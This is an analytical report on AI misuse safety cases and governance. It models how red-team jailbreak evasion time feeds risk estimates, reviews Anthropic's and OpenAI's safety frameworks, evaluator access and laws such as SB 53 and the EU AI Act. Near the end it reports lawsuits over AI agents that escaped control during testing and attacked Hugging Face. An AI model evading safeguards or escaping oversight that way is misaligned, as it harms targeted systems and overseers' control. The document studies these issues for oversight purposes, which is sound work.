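The integrals multiply the chance of success at each possible length of attempt by how common that length is, then add up the results to get the average chance that an attempt succeeds.

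| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| *t* | Time an attacker puts into an attempt | |
| *f*(*t*) | How common attempts of length *t* are (a probability density) | Experts |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Experts |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same chance with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
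| *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) | The same chance with the safeguarded model | Calculated from the rule below |
| *r* | Number of requests fulfilled so far | |
| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* answers | Red teaming |

The red team's results enter through a rule that shifts the success curve:

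*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

With the unprotected model, an attacker needs time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests. With safeguards, getting the same answers takes an additional *E*(*r*) to evade them. The rule assumes that the attacker's chance of success is the same in both cases because the help received is the same.

Suppose an attacker makes five requests per eight-hour day, so that 100 requests take 20 days. If a single seven-hour jailbreak unlocks everything, the attacker reaches the same point on day 21. If every answer costs seven hours, evasion takes about 88 days and the attacker gets there on day 108. Anyone who gives up after 100 days never does. (*E*(*r*) varies between attackers, so a full calculation would repeat this for many values and average the results.)

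The published formula for *R*ₙₒₙₑ appears to contain a misprint. It has *p*ₚᵣₑ, the success curve for the unprotected model, where it should have *p*ₙₒₙₑ according to the definitions. As printed, the formula would compare the safeguarded model with the unprotected one. Under the shift rule, safeguards can only delay attackers, so uplift could never be above zero, and a developer with no safeguards would pass.

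The same model can also include defences outside the company. For example, repairing vulnerable software could lower the chance of success or the damage each success causes, even if jailbreaks became no harder to find.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year. For simplicity, let each success count as one unit of damage, so *D* is 1 and each risk is an expected number of successes.

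| Situation | Average chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5% | 0.10 | |
| Safeguarded model | 0.8% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Unprotected model | 3% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The limit is 0.1 extra successes a year, or one every ten years. The safeguarded model's uplift is 0.06, or about one every 17 years, so the developer can release it. If a universal jailbreak spreads and the safeguards stop working, uplift rises towards 0.5 and the model exceeds the limit.

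The safeguarded model adds 0.3 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, so the limit allows at most 33 attempts a year. If the experts estimate 20 attempts but the true number is 34, the model should have failed, even if the red team made no mistakes.

### Testing after release and the deadline for correction

The imaginary developer follows three policies. It does not release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps testing after release, and its red teamers also look for jailbreaks that other people have posted or put up for sale. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer corrects this within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

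The month is a placeholder. To check whether it is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. Risk takes time to rise because most attackers still have much of their project left to do. An attacker who is halfway through keeps that progress and then advances at the speed the unprotected model allows. With the simulation's illustrative settings, risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears.

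Other settings can give a much shorter time. In the invented example, if uplift rose evenly from 0.06 to 0.5 over a year, it would pass the limit of 0.1 after about 33 days, and a one-month deadline would only just work. If the rise took six months, uplift would pass the limit after 17 days. So a developer has to calculate its deadline from its own estimates instead of borrowing one.

### The argument, premise by premise

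Written out, the argument for release depends on seven premises:

1. The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer studied.
2. The test requests represent what those novices would ask.
3. The red teamers are at least as able, well equipped and motivated as the attackers.
4. The safeguards in use are at least as strong as the ones tested, and they stay in place.
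5. The experts' estimates of attempts, success and harm are not too low.
6. The model affects risk only by saving attackers time, and the safeguards only by costing them time.
7. The developer notices a failure and corrects it before risk passes the limit.

If all seven hold and the calculated uplift is below *T*, the conclusion follows.

A developer would need several such arguments to cover the routes to harm from its products. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes misuse in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Not all the people of concern are novices. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A scientist may need fewer answers than a novice and be better at spotting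 wrong ones. The uplift model could include scientists, but it would need separate success curves for them.

The evasion curve counts all answers equally, even though some matter more than others. Suppose a project needs 100 answers, of which 90 are in textbooks and 10 are hard to find anywhere else. If red teamers get only those 10, the curve shows that they have a tenth of the answers, although they may have everything they needed from the model. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring each stage of the project separately and reporting the results for the hardest stage.

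Experienced professional red teamers are probably better than the average novice at defeating safeguards. But novices can copy a method from someone more skilled than the professionals, and Anthropic's bug bounty participants missed universal jailbreaks that other experts found. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating for this by giving red teamers full knowledge of the defences or by loosening the safeguards during the test. Red teamers' incentives also matter. In the misuse example, contractors get a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

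**Safeguards that stay in place.** Anthropic's experience shows how this premise can fail. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of its models helping people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed real-time classifiers among the protections. But the company had been running contractors' conversations without its biological filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February assessment had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic later raised its rating for that period from very low to low. The company may have tested its classifiers well, but those tests could not measure the risk from traffic that bypassed them.

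### How good the experts' numbers are

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses real evidence to make a similar calculation for lone attackers trying to start an epidemic. It combines the number of people able to make a virus, the share who would try, the share whom the authorities would stop, and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. Righetti estimates the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%. Without added safeguards, this would rise to 1.0% if AI systems became good enough at coaching people through laboratory work and attack planning.

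The 90% range around that 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%. The lower end equals the central estimate without such AI systems, and the upper end is almost 90 times as high. A review panel of six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave central estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. In a separate survey of 46 experts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5%.

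All three pairs of figures imply that risk would rise five- to sevenfold. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, though people who read the same research may share its mistakes. The agreement also doesn't settle whether a model passes, because uplift is the difference between the two figures in a pair, not their ratio. A sixfold rise adds 0.5 percentage points if the risk starts at 0.1%, but 1.5 points if it starts at 0.3%.

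Subject experts may not be the best forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters also expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement in laboratory work, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would only double. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that trial results depend on who takes part, for how long and at which tasks.

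A developer can allow for all this by choosing pessimistic numbers, but the overestimates multiply. If its figures for the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the damage are each three times too high, its estimate of uplift is 27 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The uncertainty is a reason to distrust a test result that only narrowly passes, but a phrase such as "very low but not negligible" hides the uncertainty without reducing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

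The choice of baseline can matter as much as any estimate. The misuse example compares the model with a world that has no AI assistant. Anthropic reports both its marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the absolute risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. Suppose five companies each offered the unprotected model from the invented example. Each could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change little, even though together they caused 0.5 extra successes a year. A company that reported only marginal risk could therefore pass with hardly any safeguards.

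### Time, detection and fast harms

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their model's assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative. That is difficult for the assumption that the AI model changes only time, because a capable AI model might also tempt people who would never have tried without it. If releasing the safeguarded AI model in the invented example doubled the attempts to 40, there would be 0.32 successes a year, and uplift would be 0.22 instead of 0.06.

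*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a more flexible approach. It links AI systems' scores on benchmark tests to the number of attackers, the damage per attack, and the chance of success at each step of an attack, given success at the previous step. This captures more of what a model might change, but experts have to estimate many more numbers.

The one-month correction deadline also has a gap, because the month starts when the developer identifies the problem, which may be long after attackers do. In the simulation where risk passes the limit after three months, a developer that needs a month to fix the safeguards has two months to notice the jailbreak. Detection can easily take longer than the fix. The Next Web reports that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had gained access to models outside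 their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

Some harms happen too fast for a developer to correct its safeguards. If an attacker needs only two or three answers, there is little evasion time to add up, and a ban may come after the attacker has them all. The same is true of attacks that take only hours, as might be possible with a model like OpenAI's Astra, which does not need a person to guide each step. A promise to repair the safeguards within a month would do little for the victims of such an attack. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a developer would need safeguards that work from the first day, or would have to restrict who can use the ability.

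Cyberattacks come in so many forms that no set of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harmful task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If red teamers cannot get the model to help with that task, they probably cannot get it to help with the others. The developer would still have to justify the choice of task.

Almost the whole argument fails for an open-weight model, because nobody can correct the release afterwards and *E*(*r*) shrinks to the one-off effort of removing any protection in the weights. The developer would instead have to argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, or that society can withstand their misuse.

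### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of the safety case but left out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case begins when engineers start designing a system and continues until they retire it. Most AI versions begin with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to deploy. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

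The criticism is aimed at the wider literature and is only partly fair to the misuse example, much of which deals with what happens after release. But the example does start with a model that is already dangerous, and it does not cover whether the developer could have filtered the training data so that a jailbreak would give access to fewer dangerous capabilities.

Feakins and colleagues also object to claims that rest directly on evidence with no explanation of why the evidence supports them. The misuse example has this fault in important places. It offers only "Expert assessment" as support for the claim that the requests are representative, and it offers the same support for the claims that the uplift model's assumptions and estimates are conservative. A reviewer would want to know who the experts were, what they examined, and what would have changed their minds.

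British safety regulation also requires more than meeting a limit. Under a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the invented example, an uplift of 0.06 is below the limit of 0.1, so the developer needs to do nothing more. Under ALARP, the developer would also have to consider whether a cheap measure, such as a stricter identity check, could reduce the uplift to 0.03.

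A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. Engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues connect it to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and his view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is real because people whose job is to argue that a product is safe tend to look for reasons why it is.

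As one remedy, Shah and colleagues propose that red teamers start from the written argument (the safety case), identify the assumptions it depends on, and look for situations in which those assumptions fail. In Anthropic's February report, an obvious assumption to check would have been that the biological filters were running on all the traffic that needed them.

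## Who checks the claims, and what binds a company to them

Anthropic wrote its February risk report itself, decided which parts the public could read, and set its own rating of the risk. Most developers' safety documents come about in much the same way. How far an outsider can rely on one depends on four things that people often run together:

- **Publication**: outsiders can read what the company claims or promises.
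- **Review**: somebody who does not answer to the company has examined the evidence.
- **Legal duty**: a regulator or court could hold the company to its words.
- **Consequence**: the company loses something if it breaks them.

Legal duties, checks and consequences can each exist without the others. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 were a severe consequence, but the government based them on its powers over sensitive exports, not on any promise Anthropic had made about safeguards. A company can also ignore a legal duty without consequence if no regulator checks whether it complies.

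### What Anthropic took out of its policy and what it put in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first published safety framework, and its February 2026 rewrite is an unusually well-documented case of a company revising its own promises. Earlier versions set the safeguards and security measures required at each level of capability. Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund, giving their own views in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* on GovAI's website, quote the old description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 leaves that language out.

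The new policy has one list of what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" the second list but does not promise to carry it out alone.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. Its own list includes keeping at least the current classifiers, access controls and security measures for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But it weakened its commitments on future safeguards. It moved protection of model weights against theft by governments to the industry list, and its policy now specifies measures for one capability level ahead instead of two.

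Version 3.0 also drops radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories. It no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these changes in the policy. The omission of cyber operations looks odd beside the June dispute between the government and Anthropic over cyber safeguards. Anthropic did have strong cyber safeguards on Fable 5, but the core policy did not state what standard they had to meet.

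In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover the models it has released and internal models that could add significant risk. One Roadmap goal is to develop a red-teaming method that surpasses the combined contributions of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. These goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

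Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted". "Highly capable" meant roughly that the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. Separately, a third party checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures. That check could establish that a report came out on time, but not that its risk rating was right.

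Anthropic (2026) logs each version of its policy on a public page, with marked-up comparisons for half of them, and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose its directors and has no financial stake in it. The April revisions allow the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Management therefore no longer has sole control over whether a review takes place, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's own structure.

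Another April revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, so the clause contains no commitment that an outsider could check. Because the policy went through four versions in about three months, anyone checking a model's release against it also needs the version in force at the time. The log makes that version easy to find, whereas SaferAI found unannounced changes in other frameworks.

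### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do, so a careful company that stops to build safeguards may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic says it would then lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The promise to pause in Anthropic's old policy always had a condition attached. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version added a much broader exception, in a footnote, that did not require an emergency. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US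 government to act.

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started with strong future measures that it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker measures and adds the stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Both approaches might lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic no longer has to announce a retreat to end up with the weaker ones.

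A commitment that depends on other companies acting first can leave every company waiting. If five companies each promise to adopt an expensive safeguard once the other four have adopted it, all five can keep their promises forever without any of them adopting it.

Another clause in version 3.0 works better. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. If all five companies had this clause, one company adopting better safeguards would oblige the other four to try to match them under the same conditions. Williams and Freund call the clause a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it.

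This is hard to check because Anthropic judges both the evidence and the cost, and companies rarely publish measurements that would show whose safeguards are stronger. Independent comparisons such as FAR.AI's, which tested several companies' models against the same attacks, could supply that evidence. Critics could then point to a specific gap and ask what Anthropic had done about it.

### A broken promise or an honest one

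When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it also assessed the old one. The policy, it said, had pushed its staff to develop better classifiers, which the company activated in May 2025, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But the company found the capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

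Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but they mostly had not. Some of the measures it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company to carry out alone. It cites a RAND report that found the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that keeping the old structure but defining the later levels so that they were easy to meet would have defeated the purpose.

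The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Williams and Freund report similar complaints from people who had understood the pause to be binding, and they fault the company for not correcting that impression. On the public record, there is a stronger case that Anthropic damaged trust than that it breached a commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached a level where it would have had to pause, and the footnote would have allowed it to avoid pausing anyway. But people had relied on the headline promise when they judged the company, and Anthropic benefited from the misunderstanding.

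Williams and Freund were rather negative about the text at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report will cause less alarm than halting work. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why, and they prefer the last.

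Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It could have made easy promises that were entirely within its power to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic when they weaken their own commitments, without publishing any reports of their own.

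The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, calls for quantitative thresholds in its summer 2026 edition. With such thresholds, Anthropic could still revise its policy again, but readers could see how much the revision weakened or strengthened a promise. The panel can grade companies without their permission, but the index creates no legal duty, and a poor grade harms only a company's reputation.

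### Release reviews at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI described its own system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes. Before a public release, the company runs further safety tests and examines the alerts the model set off during internal use. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

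EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. This is useful evidence, because a review that never delays anything may be a formality. But outsiders still cannot tell how often a review failed to stop a model that it should have stopped. They would need each review's criteria, date and result, and any objections that the leadership overruled.

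OpenAI is also moving toward safety cases. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Much of this concerns containing a model during training. A safety case for misuse would need different evidence, such as the effort needed to evade safeguards and estimates of how many people would try.

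The internal group that advises OpenAI's leadership on safeguards also handles disagreements about whether the company should publicly disclose an incident. The nonprofit board's safety committee is supposed to be able to halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, directors making safety decisions may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule gives the committee more independence than an ordinary team of managers has, but the public cannot see how the committee uses that independence.

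A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to enforce such a framework from outside. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level, and so had violated California's new law, SB 53. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do the latter, and said it was confident that it had complied.

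The missing safeguards were meant to stop the model from acting on aims of its own, not to prevent misuse, but the same dispute could arise over a promise about jailbreaks. Both sides had read the same published document. OpenAI had an advantage because it wrote the sentence, interpreted it and tested the model for the condition that its interpretation added.

### Who can look, and who can say no

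An outside check could settle some of these disputes. The main kinds of check differ in what the checker can see and who can prevent the check.

| Checker | Access needed | Who usually pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The model before release, and preferably details of its safeguards | Taxpayers | The developer, where testing is voluntary |
| Contracted red team | The model with the safeguards customers will get | The developer | The developer, which also sets the terms |
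| Embedded assessor | Staff, internal documents and systems | Depends on the agreement | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| Covert tester | An ordinary account | The tester | Nobody in advance, though the developer may ban the account |
| Reader using a reporting standard | The published report | The reader | Nobody, but the developer can leave details out |

The US Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots covertly, so no company could refuse. The test could show that safeguards had failed, but not why, or whether a company had known about the weakness. An invited tester can learn more but depends more on the company's goodwill. Government institutes have an advantage over contractors because they don't need the developer's fees, but they still need its cooperation to test the next model.

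STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires the least access, because anyone can compare a company's report with the list of things it should contain. A complete report can still describe a weak safeguard. The standard works best as preparation for other checks, since a reviewer cannot repeat or criticise a test without knowing how the company ran it.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of several frontier companies committed in September 2026 to embedded assessment, which gives outside evaluators access like an employee's to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that this might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify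 a developer's specific safety claims.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern models internally. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. It says developers should begin with three areas: how they monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models are aligned.

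Misuse by customers is not among the three, but an assessor with that kind of access could answer several questions about it that nobody else can. An embedded assessor could check whether the classifiers run on all the traffic they should, since Anthropic's missed traffic from its contractors. The assessor could also check whether the company released the same version it tested, how quickly staff banned abusive accounts, and whether the company ran tests it never published.

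Access of this kind can compromise the assessor. A person who works beside a company's staff for months may come to see things their way or hope for a job there. More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and more than one evaluating organisation at each company. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. A fixed fee from the developer would apparently still be acceptable, so an evaluator could be free to criticise the company in its current report but depend on it for the next contract.

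In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a pilot that covers safeguards as well as alignment and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says its protocols include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a way to resolve disputes, cooling-off periods and rules on publication.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot. But he concluded that it did not meet the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible but feared that the company was retreating from the stronger promise. Altman's pledge was not legally binding,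 so critics could do little except point out the difference.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter is the most specific of the current texts on misuse. The risks that every signatory must examine include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations. The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse harmful requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

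Signatories to that chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, decide in advance what level they will accept, and hold back a model that exceeds it. They must report to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, but this standard again depends on the word "sufficiently".

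A company can decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did, and show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

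California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with very large computing power to write, publish and comply with its own framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to subjects listed in the law, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not set the thresholds or require third-party assessment.

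If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue under these rules, for up to $1 million per violation. The rules for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

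SB 53 covers only some kinds of misuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore comply with the law even if its framework did not address criminals who direct a model step by step through an attack on a hospital.

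New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in exchange for amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

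Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The table shows where each arrangement stands on the four points.

| Arrangement | Published | Outside review | Legal duty | Consequence of a breach |
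|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Procedures every year, Risk Reports in some cases | None of its own | Mainly reputation |
| OpenAI's release reviews | In outline | Some tests by outside parties | None of their own | Mainly reputation |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Protocols published | Yes, by four organisations | None of their own | Mainly reputation |
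| EU code, safety chapter | Partly, with fuller reports to the AI Office | Usually | Through the AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Framework and a report on each model | The company describes its approach | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Framework | Not a general requirement | Yes, from 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 | Framework | Annual audits from 2028 | Yes, from 2027 | Depends partly on what auditors find |

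Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a second document for legal purposes. Anthropic's is its Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says that its legal document applies the relevant parts of its approach, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond current legal requirements. The legal document repeats language from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Separating the two documents is a sensible way to deal with several laws at once, but it also means that a company could weaken the more ambitious one without touching the one that regulators are most likely to enforce. The ban on misleading statements may still apply to both.

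States can also use older laws to sue companies over their promises. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and over similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight but failed to follow its own internal policies. The case is about models that escaped during testing, when OpenAI had left out or removed the safeguards it puts on public products, so it will not show directly whether those safeguards work. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

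The investigation also shows that a regulator with legal powers may have trouble getting evidence. The California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). By the time of the lawsuit, the state complained that OpenAI had supplied little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is accurate, the attorney general had less access to OpenAI's systems than the company was about to offer its four assessors.

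Private groups are trying the same route. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, also over incidents in which models acted without human control. They are asking for court orders rather than money.

### When the law enforces a company's own words

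A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones, which leave little to enforce. A company that writes a precise framework takes on liabilities that a vaguer competitor avoids.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, after promising to run them at least every three months. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. Had the promise been part of a framework under SB 53, the delay could in principle have counted as a violation. A company that had promised to test its models "regularly" would have had no missed deadline to disclose. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the ambiguity of its commitment as part of its defence.

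A company's lawyers might therefore recommend fewer numbers, and SaferAI's study found that most frameworks have few to begin with.

The extra liability is probably small, however. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and an attorney general is unlikely to pursue a company over a test that was three days late. This also makes the law a weak deterrent for a company that expects to earn billions from a new model. A regulator could give companies more reason to report mistakes by treating reported ones more leniently than hidden ones. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental rule violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which is a large part of why they report.

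Vague claims also carry some legal risk. A company that assures the public that its safeguards are strong, without saying how strong, leaves a judge to decide what the assurance meant. California's case against OpenAI is based largely on such assurances. An honest company is safer making a specific statement, such as "five outside teams failed to find a universal jailbreak in 300 hours," because it can prove the statement is true.

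Auditors may also add pressure. An auditor asked to confirm that a company has "sufficiently minimised" a risk must either accept the company's definition or ask for a better one. If auditors compete for business by being easy to satisfy, they will accept the definition. The usefulness of Illinois's audits will therefore depend on who qualifies as an auditor and what standard they apply. California legislators have proposed rules on independent safety assessments (SB 813) and AI auditors (AB 1405), and OpenAI supports both bills.

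The most direct remedy is to set minimum contents for a framework. For each serious kind of misuse, a law could require every company to state all the parts of a checkable commitment, from the trigger to the consequence. Companies would still choose the values, and some would choose lax ones, but a customer or legislator could then see, for example, that one company tests for 30 hours and another for 300. The EU code already does part of this by requiring measurable tiers.

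Requiring minimum contents would also help with the problem of competitors, since being specific would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes there is a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation. OpenAI now wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to toughen a law the company had once opposed.

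If lawmakers set a fixed list of metrics, they could choose one that goes out of date within a year, and companies would keep optimising for it. They can reduce this risk by requiring a metric in law and letting a regulator update which ones are acceptable. Small developers might also struggle to pay for expert testing, although the current state laws apply their heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues.

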